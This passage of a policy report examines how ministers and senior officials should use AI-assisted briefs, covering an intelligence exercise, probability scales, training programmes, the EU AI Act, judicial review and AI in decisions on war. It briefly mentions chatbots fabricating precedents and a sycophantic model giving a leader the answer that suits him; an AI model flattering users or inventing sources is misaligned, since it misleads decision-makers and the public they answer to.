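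The officials were far more suspicious of these outputs than they usually are of intelligence. All of them disliked relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Most would have used the finding to start an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone.

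Participants' knowledge of AI varied widely, so those with technical expertise led the conversation and the others dropped out of parts of it. One of them said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This matters in a cabinet or a national security council, where ministers are supposed to decide together. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war had called for collective debate among people who understood how strong the evidence was. If only two of eight ministers follow the discussion of a model and the rest stay quiet, those two make the decision, even though it is formally collective.

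One exercise with sixteen people is thin evidence. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. Officials under observation have a reason to look careful, so the exercise probably overstates how sceptical they would be at the end of a long day. The models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's, and fewer officials used them every week.

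### How much uncertainty should reach the minister

British analysts already have standard ways of expressing doubt. The Probability Yardstick ties words to ranges, so that "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75%. A separate rating describes how sound the evidence is. Hughes and colleagues proposed fitting AI into this scheme by simplifying the technical detail in stages:

1. The analyst receives several measures of the model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data.
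2. The analyst reduces them to two, the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. The analyst merges those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps determine the Yardstick term and the confidence statement that the minister reads.

Participants thought that in most cases the final paper only needs to mention that analysts used AI. Too much detail about a tool may even lead a reader to give it extra weight. Officials who want more detail could ask for a technical annex.

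The scheme suits a busy reader, but merging the measures loses information. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, while a second is right 95% of the time on domestic cases and 50% on foreign ones. If two-thirds of the cases are domestic, both models average 80%. The analyst could see that the second model's record is uneven, but a minister with only the merged rating would treat its judgment about a foreign threat as fairly reliable, even though it is right only half the time on foreign cases.

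Hughes and colleagues concluded that decision-makers need a baseline understanding of AI before they rest a major decision on it. The example of the two models suggests why. The analyst rates a model with one question in mind, and only the minister may know that the decision depends on a different one. The best objection to training ministers at all is the view of one interviewee, who thought that if a report demands any skill or interpretation from its reader, "it has gone wrong". Nobody expects a minister to check an engineer's calculations before opening a bridge, and by the same reasoning the analyst should do the checking and the minister should trust the rating. Hughes and colleagues accept part of this, since they hold the analyst responsible for evaluating the model and want every final assessment to be readable without technical knowledge.

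Hughes and colleagues recommended basic briefings for decision-makers and their staff on how AI works and how experts test it. Before a meeting that relied heavily on AI-enriched intelligence, they could also attend a short expert briefing, drawing on the government's network of chief scientific advisers. Analysts would get their own training, after a study of what they lacked. The recommendations also included standard wording for AI-related caveats and a formal accreditation programme for the systems.

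Under these proposals, the expert briefings would be optional, so the officials who know least may skip them. The stated purpose of the basic briefings is to build decision-makers' trust in the assessments, which a course can do even when the system does not deserve that trust. Appropriate reliance would require some officials to come away trusting a particular model less. Hughes and colleagues add that the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI, but the model's record would be a better reason to stop them.

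The study is unclassified and leaves out how much British intelligence assessment used AI in 2024, so outsiders have no baseline for judging what the government has adopted since.

### What each level needs to learn

Intelligence is a special case, but most training has to serve a whole administration. The OECD brief *Building an AI-ready public workforce* divides staff into three groups. General employees need to know what AI can do, where it is risky and how to protect data, and they need to think critically and use their own judgement. Leaders need to understand how AI could help or harm their organisation's strategic goals, and be able to manage governance, data infrastructure and change. Digital and data professionals need the technical skills to build and maintain systems, and detailed knowledge of ethics and regulation.

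The division makes sense for a director who runs a benefits agency. It fits a minister less well, because doubting a particular output is a skill listed for general employees but not for leaders. A leader trained only from the leaders' list could write a good AI strategy and still accept a fabricated precedent from an AI tool. Ministers who read AI-assisted briefs or question a chatbot themselves are general users as well as leaders, so they need the skills on both lists.

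The OECD also cites evidence on training in general suggesting that courses with a trainer, online or in person, work better than courses people take alone, and that training should include practical tasks from the participants' own jobs. Such courses cost more per head, so governments tend to give everyone a short online module and keep the intensive teaching for selected groups. According to the OECD, most public institutions have no structured way of finding out which AI skills they lack.

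### A syllabus for a senior official

A course for ministers and top officials has to fit into a few hours. It can start by explaining, without mathematics, how a language model produces text one token at a time. An official who understands that the model writes false statements as fluently as true ones will stop treating polished writing as a sign of sound research.

Training should next cover how AI systems typically fail. Fabrication and sycophancy are the best-known failures, but omission is probably more common in a ministry, because readers can't tell from a summary what it left out. Hughes and colleagues compare the problem to searching the same haystack again and again while the rest of the field goes unexamined. Forecasting and classification systems can also become less accurate as the world changes after their training. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning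 models got worse over time, so an official should ask when somebody last tested the system. Officials are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever they heard first. A minister who reads an AI warning of an imminent attack may stay alarmed after human analysts have played it down. Reading the analysts' view first is an easy way to reduce this risk.

Stated confidence deserves the most time, since the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a system screens 10,000 social media accounts for a foreign influence campaign, and 100 of them really belong to it. The system catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 accounts, which makes 495. The minister receives a list of 585 accounts, of which 90 are hostile:

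precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Precision is the share of the system's flags that are right, here 15%. Recall is the share of real cases that it catches, here 90%. The supplier could also truthfully call the system 95% accurate, because it sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 accounts correctly. A minister who wants to ban the flagged accounts needs to know the precision.

When a chatbot writes that it is 90% sure, it has generated that figure in the same way as the rest of its text. The figure is informative only if somebody has checked many such answers and found that about 90% were right. Statisticians call a system that passes this test calibrated.

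Officials can practise neutral framing with a chatbot in fifteen minutes. They leave their own opinion out of the question, then open a new conversation and ask the reverse. If the chatbot gives strong reasons to approve a merger and equally strong reasons to block it, its verdict depends on the framing, though the arguments on each side may still be useful. A minister can check the framing behind a brief by asking staff for the exact question they gave the chatbot.

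The next habit is to ask what was checked and by whom. "We checked it" may mean that an analyst opened every source, or that a colleague found the text convincing. A useful answer includes the name of the person who checked, the claims they compared with the sources, and the claims nobody compared.

An official also has to know when to do without AI input, such as when the material is secret and the government has not approved the chatbot for it, or when an unconfirmed output would be the only basis for an irreversible action. Hughes and colleagues concluded that using an uninterpretable system as the sole basis for a strategic decision would conflict with analytical rigour and transparency. They also warned that if a tool demonstrably finds things that people miss, analysts who ignore it breach their own standard of covering all the relevant evidence.

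Senior officials have the most power when buying and overseeing systems, because a supplier will agree to conditions before signing a contract that it may resist later. Officials should ask how often the system errs on cases like their department's own, who may change the underlying model, and what happens to the records if the contract ends. In Australia, suppliers must now declare any planned use of AI when they respond to a request for a quote, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). Australian agencies must also put high-risk uses under a designated board or senior executive and review them every year, according to ACS (2025), the country's professional body for computing. An executive who cannot interpret an error rate will struggle to carry out that review properly.

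### Two pages on bird flu

A hypothetical case shows how these lessons might work together. At six in the evening an agriculture minister receives a two-page brief. Officials recommend an immediate ban on moving poultry in one county, because the department's early-warning model has detected a probable outbreak of bird flu at a large farm "with 87% confidence". They add that inspection reports show rising deaths at neighbouring farms. The second page has three options: a ban tonight, a ban tomorrow, or no ban. A footnote states that staff used AI to prepare the brief.

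The minister first asks how often the model has been right when it gave a score this high. The modelling team finds that laboratory tests confirmed infection at 15 of the last 50 farms with scores between 80% and 90%. The 87% was the model's raw score, and based on those results, the chance of an outbreak is closer to 30%.

She then asks which parts of the brief came from AI and who checked them against the sources. A language model had summarised forty inspection reports, and nobody had opened them. An official spends ten minutes reading the reports for the three farms with rising deaths. At two of the farms, the inspector had blamed a broken ventilation system, which the summary didn't mention.

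Her third question is what the analyst asked the chatbot to do. The prompt was "Give options for the timing of a movement ban", so every option involved a ban. Nobody had asked about alternatives, such as having a vet take samples that evening, which could produce a result in twelve hours.

The decision also depends on the cost of being wrong in either direction. A ban costs farmers £3 million a day, so a twelve-hour overnight ban costs £1.5 million. If the farm is infected, delaying the ban by twelve hours adds an estimated £4 million in losses. If the probability of infection is *p*, the expected cost of waiting for the test is *p* × £4 million.

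| Probability of infection | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of a ban overnight | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in the brief | £3.5 million | £1.5 million | Ban tonight |
| 30%, from the model's record | £1.2 million | £1.5 million | Test first |

The two choices have the same expected cost at a probability of 37.5%, so the answer to the first question reverses the decision. The minister should also ask where the £4 million came from. If the true figure is £6 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to £1.8 million and the ban is the better choice even at 30%.

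She could ask these questions without understanding the model, but she needed staff who could answer them. If the modelling team had never compared its scores with laboratory results, the truthful answer to her first question would have been that nobody knew what 87% meant. This is a good reason to train private offices and analysts together with the minister.

### What governments actually teach

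Australia has made basic AI training compulsory for government staff. An earlier version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* only "strongly recommends" it, but under version 2.0, agencies must train all staff in responsible AI use. According to ACS, the deadline is twelve months. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard module takes 20 to 30 minutes and covers how generative AI works, how to write prompts and verify outputs, and how to handle sensitive information. Agencies monitor completion rates, which don't measure what staff learned.

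Senior managers can also take the APS Academy's *AI Foundations for senior leaders*, a five-and-a-half-hour workshop in Canberra with 25 seats at A$1,225 each. Participants bring a laptop with a government AI assistant and practise prompting and reviewing on their own work. They study risks, their obligations under government policy and how to lead a team through adoption. Buckley, who works on AI capability at the academy, says they hear from a leader who has recently taken an AI project through an agency. The academy also offers a video series for the senior executive service. The advertised topics don't include stated confidence or when to refuse AI input. The workshop is meant for managers up to deputy secretary, one rank below department heads, and the compulsory module applies to agency staff, so neither covers ministers.

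Australia appears to be putting AI tools ahead of training in its public service. Its plan for AI in the service has A$225.2 million over four years, according to the Department of Finance. About A$166 million of that pays for a government AI platform and chat assistant. Training and workforce planning together get A$22.1 million, or roughly a tenth of the total.

Every Australian agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer from its existing senior leaders by July 2026. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *People*, a chapter of the same plan, these officers drive adoption and give "contestable advice", while separate accountable officials handle compliance. Small agencies may give both jobs to one person. An agency head with doubts about a system would then have to raise them with the colleague responsible for driving its adoption. Training the agency head matters more in that case,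 because he or she can't count on that colleague to raise objections.

Britain relies on an annual training campaign called One Big Thing. *All civil servants to get AI training* (Markson, 2025) reported in June that AI would be the next theme. The course opened in October with four 15-minute modules, followed by activities in each department. All civil servants were invited, but probably not all took part. In the previous round, on innovation, the Cabinet Office counted 161,152 people who completed the online class, about 29% of the civil service.

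The 2026 theme is "AI in Action". On 27 October 2026 the government also opened a National School of Government and Public Services near York, with AI among its first subjects (Cabinet Office, *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government*, 2026). Neither that announcement nor the one for the 2025 campaign mentions the kind of ministerial briefings that Hughes and colleagues had recommended. A report by the Fabian Society and the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, warned that state reform will falter without training, according to Markson's *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (2026).

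The longest course for senior people is a free online programme for American federal, state and local leaders, run by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service (2026). It takes six half-days over four months. The explicitly non-technical course teaches leaders to find opportunities for AI and guide their organisation's strategy. New Zealand has a three-part masterclass for senior leaders, which the minister responsible, Judith Collins, presented as a way to increase the uptake of AI, according to Inside Government's *AI training to boost public service productivity*. Ireland's Institute of Public Administration teaches a masterclass in person.

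| Programme | Participants | Length | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, AI fundamentals | All agency staff, compulsory | 20–30 minutes | Online, alone |
| UK, One Big Thing 2025 | All civil servants | 1 hour, plus departmental activities | Online, alone |
| France, national health insurance fund | Fund staff | 1 hour | Online, alone |
| Australia, AI Foundations | General staff | 2.5 hours | Online, with a trainer |
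| Australia, AI Foundations for senior leaders | Senior managers | 5.5 hours | In person |
| US, AI Government Leadership Program | Senior leaders at all levels of government | 6 half-days | Online sessions |
| Austria, federal certificate | Public servants | 8 days within 3 years | Several courses on AI, digital or data topics |

Most of the courses for leaders teach them how to promote AI. That follows from the OECD's list and from governments' hopes for productivity, but the case for training calls for more than that. The minister with the bird flu brief didn't need help finding a use for AI, because her department had already found one. Training hours and completion rates also don't measure whether trained officials use AI any better.

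### The duty in European law

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act's definition of users, which it calls deployers, includes public authorities, so the duty covers ministries.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the obligation with encouragement, as reported in Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty, according to the summary of its amendments in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament approved a compromise on 16 June 2026, and the amended Act came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*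 (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. It does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and member states must support organisations' efforts.

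So the duty remains in a weaker form. The original Article 4 required organisations only to make their best efforts towards a sufficient level of literacy, and the new wording sets no such level. The legislators' main reason was that the stricter rule did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. That reason hardly applies to a finance ministry, which has a training budget and takes decisions that affect millions of people, but the law relaxes the duty for ministries too.

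Article 4 also probably does not cover many of the most senior officials. A minister who types questions into a department's chatbot arguably uses AI on the department's behalf, but one who only reads an AI-assisted brief probably does not. In that case, the department could comply by training the analyst who wrote the brief. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so Article 4 does not apply to intelligence assessments like those in the CETaS exercise, even in EU countries.

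## The case for outside checks and for decisions kept from AI

Training can teach a minister what to ask about a brief, but it can't give her the time to ask or make her staff welcome the question. Some researchers and lawyers therefore hold that officials' own judgement cannot be the main safeguard, however good their training. Some want people outside the decision to check AI systems before and after officials use them. Others want to keep AI, or at least its recommendations, out of certain decisions.

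### Why a human reviewer may not be enough

Many governments require a person to review what an algorithm produces. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals that call for such review. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as European data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. All 41 are based on the assumption that the reviewer can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

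Most of the research Green reviewed suggests otherwise. London police who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations, a common remedy, can make people trust wrong ones more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

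Green also objects that the requirement makes bad systems look safe. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline for trusting a tool that their leaders had chosen. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify its use.

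This evidence comes from casework, and from risk scores and face matches rather than language models. It also has exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, reports that a social worker had Copilot summarise an assessment and, when she read the summary, found that it described something completely different. Knowing the case probably helped her catch the error. A minister with a summary of forty studies has usually read none of them, so she has much less to compare it with.

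Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, extend the argument to language models, using policing as their example. An officer given a risk score still has to weigh it against everything else known about the person. When a language model writes the whole assessment, it does that job too, and the officer can find a mistake only by working out the correct assessment, which takes as long as doing the job without the model. They conclude that for such tasks a government cannot have both the full time saving and real oversight.

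Relins and Birks are too pessimistic about invented sources, which a reviewer can catch quickly because checking a quotation takes a minute even if finding it would have taken an afternoon. Their argument fits omitted studies much better. They also criticise rules that reserve strict scrutiny for high-stakes uses, and this applies well to ministries. A minister might end a bus subsidy because of a summary of replies about bus routes, even though writing the summary looks like clerical work. For policing, they want a pause on operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to test them on particular police tasks, and an independent national body to produce the evidence.

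### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before anyone uses it. The agency first asks whether the use crosses a red line, meaning it would be unjust even if the system worked perfectly. If it doesn't, whether the use is justified depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in tests, given the stakes. Green does not want to ban algorithms or remove human reviewers.

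| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Most decisions that reach a minister need a lot of discretion, because officials settle the routine ones lower down. Under this scheme AI could at most assist with them, and only if the department had shown that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. The department would have to test this in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, rather than test the algorithm alone, and keep monitoring after adoption.

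The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body could refuse it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval since 2018 before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to public comments. If a system later caused harm, the first question would be why the agency's leaders adopted it. In a ministry, attention would go to the minister and the top civil servant before the analyst who typed the prompt.

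Outside reviewers can judge a model's reliability better than a minister, even if they are no wiser, because they can look at many cases. The minister with the bird flu brief saw one score for one farm, and only the record of 50 farms showed how reliable that score was. This advantage depends on having a record of comparable outcomes. Inspectors can use one to measure how often a model misses infected poultry, but nobody has such a record for a decision to reorganise the probation service.

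### When officials and machines act for the minister

Courts already provide one outside check, and long before AI, judges had to decide whether a decision made by someone else was still the minister's. During the Second World War, the owners of a British factory challenged its requisition because an official had signed the order instead of the minister. They lost in 1943. The court reasoned that public business could not be done if ministers had to make every such decision in person. Under the resulting Carltona principle, named after the company, officials exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a seminar by a barristers' chambers, describes the official as the minister's alter ego, not a delegate. The decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it.

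It is doubtful that software can be an alter ego. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in *AI and Public Law*, a November lecture to government lawyers, that nobody can assume that Carltona extends to an automated system, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine. Legislators seldom had such systems in mind when they wrote the statutes. A department should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way.

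The question is most pressing for systems that decide without a person. An AI-assisted brief is easier to defend, because courts let decision-makers take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. But they have also found that a Home Secretary acted unlawfully by rubber-stamping other people's advice. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that they genuinely oversaw it, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions resemble the "meaningful" review that Green thinks people rarely achieve, but in court the official has to show that the review took place.

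Other rules of public law affect the content of a brief. A minister must consider every factor that the statute requires, so an AI summary that leaves one out could make her decision unlawful even if she read the whole summary. She must not apply a policy so rigidly that she ignores the merits of the case. British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and the principle of fairness often require them. In a case about prison terms, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working".

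A chatbot could cause the most trouble when officials have to give reasons for a decision. Courts distrust explanations written after someone has sued, because even an honest official may tailor them to the challenge. If a department asks a model months later why it recommended refusal, the answer is also an after-the-fact explanation. Sales thinks judges might accept later reasons somewhat more readily for automated systems, which often can't give reasons at the time of the decision, but he wants judges to look closely at cases where the responsible official cannot explain the result.

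The law also reserves some decisions for a particular person. *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* (Administrative Law Matters) explains that a statute can displace the Carltona principle by requiring the minister to act personally. In Northern Ireland in 1973, a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. *Held to account* (Parpworth, 2020) discusses whether the secretary of state had to consider the order personally. The UK Supreme Court ruled that he did, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. *Medieval institutions* (Illingworth) argues that the ruling left the Carltona principle "dangerously uncertain", and that the principle may become irrelevant as governments adopt AI.

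An Australian case from 2023 is closer to the problem of AI-assisted briefs. The immigration minister held a personal power to help people whose visa applications had failed, and officials used ministerial guidelines to decide which requests he would see. The High Court ruled that the officials had exceeded their authority, because by filtering requests they were in effect judging the public interest in his place. Software that ranks such requests would raise the same objection, even if the minister still signed every decision that reached him.

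### Why no single check suffices

Courts hear few cases, usually long after the decision was made. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, an earlier lecture given in Singapore in August 2025, Sales (2025) compared judicial review with three other ways of controlling automated government and concluded that none is enough alone. The first three columns of the table draw mainly on his comparison, and the last applies it to the hypothetical bus subsidy.

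| Mechanism | Main strength | Main weakness | Would it catch a misleading AI summary in the bus brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, principles and procurement advice | Each authority can adapt them to its own work | Nobody can enforce them | Only if the department follows its own guidance |
| Data protection law | It gives people legal rights over automated decisions about them | It covers only personal data, and courts have set few precedents | Probably not, because the decision is about routes |
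| EU AI Act | It is binding, bans some uses and places duties on suppliers | It may hold back useful services | Probably not, because its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses |
| Judicial review | It can reach most public decisions, and rulings guide later ones | Technical evidence is slow and expensive | Perhaps, if the summary left out something the minister had to consider |

For a broad policy decision, the only remaining checks are unenforceable guidance and a court case that somebody has to bring. A bus passenger would need to know that AI had summarised the replies before she could complain about the summary. She might then need the supplier's code and an expert to interpret it, whereas judicial review normally relies on written evidence about undisputed facts.

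Judges can still change how authorities behave. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its trials of live facial recognition. A lower court dismissed his claim, finding no evidence that the software discriminated. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020, holding that the force should have satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased. On this one point, the court put the burden on the authority that adopted the system, as Green wants, so Bridges did not have to prove bias.

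The same court also rejected a rule that ministers had defended partly because it made automation easier. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages in the month they arrived. If payday fell on a weekend, some claimants received two salaries in one assessment period and lost much of their benefit. The government said an automated calculation for millions of people needed a simple rule. Despite this argument, the court called the result "perverse" and found it irrational.

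### The decision to go to war

Proposals to keep decisions from AI often begin with war, partly because a missile strike can't be undone, whereas a court can strike down a benefits rule and the government can repay the claimants. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* presents nineteen policy briefs from a project that Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. The briefs cover automated self-defence and systems that advise leaders on whether to use force. Their recommendations come from individual researchers, who sometimes disagree.

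Erskine's own brief explains why AI advice can be dangerous even when leaders make the final decision. They may begin to feel that the system shares responsibility, and they may treat its prediction as permission to use force. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a neighbour's troops will cross the border within two days. International law allows force in self-defence, but the leader still has to judge whether the threat is real and whether anything short of force would stop it. The 80% figure answers only part of the first question, but it can make an attack look like the result of a calculation. Erskine fears that relying on such outputs would gradually erode the norms that restrain states from going to war.

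Deference can also become part of the procedure. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that a government may cut the time it allows for checking predictions. Even a well-trained leader who doubted a warning would then have no time to act on the doubt.

Davis makes the clearest call for a ban on automating decisions to resort to force. She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of these decisions, with enough technical training to interpret AI inputs. Benjamin Zala would limit what governments use AI-assisted nuclear warning data for, giving priority to tasks such as calculating how to evade an attack already under way or verifying arms control agreements. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, advises against replacing people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's.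 Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body with experts in law, ethics and technology as well as members of civil society. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible, whichever system advised them.

Most of these proposals would bar AI from making decisions but let it advise. Zala's limit restricts advice, though only for one kind of data. A rule that excluded AI from every discussion of war would go well beyond the project's recommendations, and some of its members would oppose it. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help a leader in a nuclear crisis notice that the other side is acting out of fear, perhaps fear of the leader's own moves. They support this with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. Thought experiments can show that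 such help is conceivable, but war games or other tests would be needed to find out whether a real system provides it.

Even a complete ban on AI use by senior officials would not keep it out of the intelligence they receive. Zala points out that governments also need to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence, including intelligence from allies. A president could refuse all AI advice on a launch decision and still receive an allied warning produced by a machine-learning system. To exclude AI from the decision, the government would have to know how every agency and ally had prepared its reports.

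### Responsibility and constitutional judgement

Another argument for reserving some decisions for people holds even if the AI is right. Ministers have authority because voters or their representatives gave it to them and can take it back. If a minister closes a hospital because a chatbot recommended it, parliament can question her but not the model, and she can't defend reasoning she didn't do. On this view, people who can be removed from office should decide what a democracy owes to patients in a remote town.

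But ministers constantly rely on economists and lawyers whom nobody elected. This is compatible with democracy because the minister weighs the advice and takes responsibility for the result, and she can do the same with a chatbot's advice. The argument is therefore strong against handing decisions to AI but weaker against consulting it. It still partly applies to consultation because a committee can call an economist and ask how he reached his figure, but it can't usefully ask a chatbot the same question.

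Constitutional questions also create a conflict of interest. When President Lee cited Gemini on who may attend his Cabinet, he was interpreting the limits of his own office. A leader in that position has a motive to keep the answer that suits him, and a sycophantic model makes that answer easy to get. Citing the model also makes the claim look more neutral than a statement from the president's own lawyers would. This is a fair reason for leaders to base such claims on statutes and named legal advisers, and to leave chatbots out.

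Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics and governance, answered a Korean journalist's questions about the affair two days after Lee's post. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) thinks the more powerful a decision-maker is, the more important it is to surround that person with a network that holds power to account. She does not ask for a ban, and she knows of "no simple way to surveil for good use". She thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, her slide named the system and gave the prompt.

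Lee met only half of that standard, since he named Gemini but did not disclose his question. Bryson warns that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones that produced its answer. This matters less for a point of law, which anyone can look up. She adds that somebody has to devote resources to such checks.

Bryson treats good use of AI and good handling of sensitive executive decisions as separate skills with separate rules. A president who consults a chatbot on a sensitive matter has to follow both sets. For difficult questions, Bryson sometimes tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. On secret matters, this practice conflicts with her advice that leaders think about espionage. Asking three foreign companies' chatbots about a planned arrest would produce more varied answers but would also reveal the plan to those companies.

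### Ireland's rule on answers to parliament

Irish government departments already keep one task from AI. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions*, reported in August that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to members of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, or to the media. The rule is narrow but justified, because a parliamentary answer is the minister's formal statement and the house relies on it to hold the government to account. A fabricated figure does more harm there than in an internal draft because it can mislead parliament.

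Keeping the rule now takes more staff time. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) reported that members had asked over 41,000 parliamentary questions in 2026 by 9 June, against 29,000 in the same period of 2025. At two hours each, the 12,000 extra questions would occupy about thirty officials full-time for those five months. The Irish Times' *Independent Ireland TD defends high number of PQs submitted* (2026) reported that the Dáil's business committee had discussed politicians' alleged use of AI. Ken O'Flynn, the member in the headline, replied that what matters is whether the information is accurate and the questions legitimate.

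O'Flynn's test could equally be used against the departments' rule, because an accurate answer informs parliament whoever or whatever drafted it. The best reply is that an official has to find the facts before writing an answer, but can approve a fluent draft without doing so. Neither side seems to have published error rates for answers written with and without AI, which would help settle the matter.

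The rule's scope is also unclear. An official who uses a permitted tool to summarise a file, then writes the answer from the summary, has not used AI to generate the answer, but any omission in the summary would carry over into what parliament is told. The public evidence of compliance is the departments' own statement that they comply.

### What outside checks cost

Outside checks take time, and the delay sometimes does harm. The disability benefit claimants described by the Tony Blair Institute would wait longer if a useful triage system spent a year in review. Osonde Osoba, a contributor to Erskine's report, describes a hypothetical case in which slow AI governance delays a state's response to a threat. An adversary who expects a slow response may be harder to deter.

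Green's procedure avoids part of this problem because the review takes place before adoption. A legislature that has approved a warning system does not need to hold a hearing when a warning arrives. But a single approval is harder for general-purpose models, because officials can use the same chatbot for hundreds of tasks and the supplier may replace the model every few months. If a review takes six months and a new model arrives every three, the department will have replaced the model before the review ends. Reviewers could instead approve a particular use, such as summarising consultation replies, and require every new version to pass a test for that use.

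Checks can also turn into paperwork. A department that has to file an impact assessment or an entry in a public register will learn what passes review, and overworked reviewers will learn to approve it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how approval of each individual decision degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many, and this can happen to outside reviewers too. The paper proposes dividing the work by stakes, so that an oversight body approves the system, staff monitor its routine output, and a person approves each decision that involves a large sum or a vulnerable group. This requires knowing the stakes in advance, which Relins and Birks doubt is possible for a summary that may circulate anywhere in an organisation.

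Supporters of rapid adoption complain that nobody measures the errors of human advisers, and they can also object that demanding proof only from AI may protect a worse process. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, but he notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. His scheme would also help answer the objection, because an experiment that compares officials with and without AI has to measure the officials' own errors.

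### Whether a prohibition can hold

A ban avoids the delay of a review but is hard to enforce. A prime minister who avoids chatbots still reads papers from dozens of people who may use them. The finished text rarely shows how its author worked, and an aide who breaks the rule has a strong reason to delete the conversation. A ban could therefore leave a government with as much AI advice as before but fewer records of it. In one example of how ordinary such use has become, The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reported that Barry Andrews, a member of the European Parliament, had used AI to help write the draft guidelines.

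Defenders can reply that governments keep many rules they can't fully enforce, such as those against leaking. Such rules still change what people may do openly. If ministers may not cite a chatbot as authority for a constitutional claim, they have to find a statute, or a lawyer who will defend the claim in public, even if a chatbot gave them the idea.

A government could also require a minister to write a short, dated note of her own view and reasons before reading any AI recommendation on a reserved subject. Compliance would be easier to verify than with a rule against using AI at all. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Those experiments did not involve ministers, and a politician who has put her view in writing may be reluctant to change it. The note would at least let an inquiry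 compare her views before and after the advice.

The remaining objection is that banning AI from a decision may discard good advice. This loss matters more when someone can tell good advice from bad beforehand and the government can recover from a mistake. Officials can compare a poultry disease model with laboratory results and lift a mistaken poultry ban the next day, so excluding the model would lose useful advice. No government has a long series of similar nuclear crises on which to test an adviser, and a mistaken launch cannot be undone. The dispute over Cabinet attendance in Seoul falls between these cases, because no record of past answers could show whether Gemini is good at such judgements, but the president can stop inviting the agency's chief to meetings.

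## Do officials follow AI advice too much or too little?

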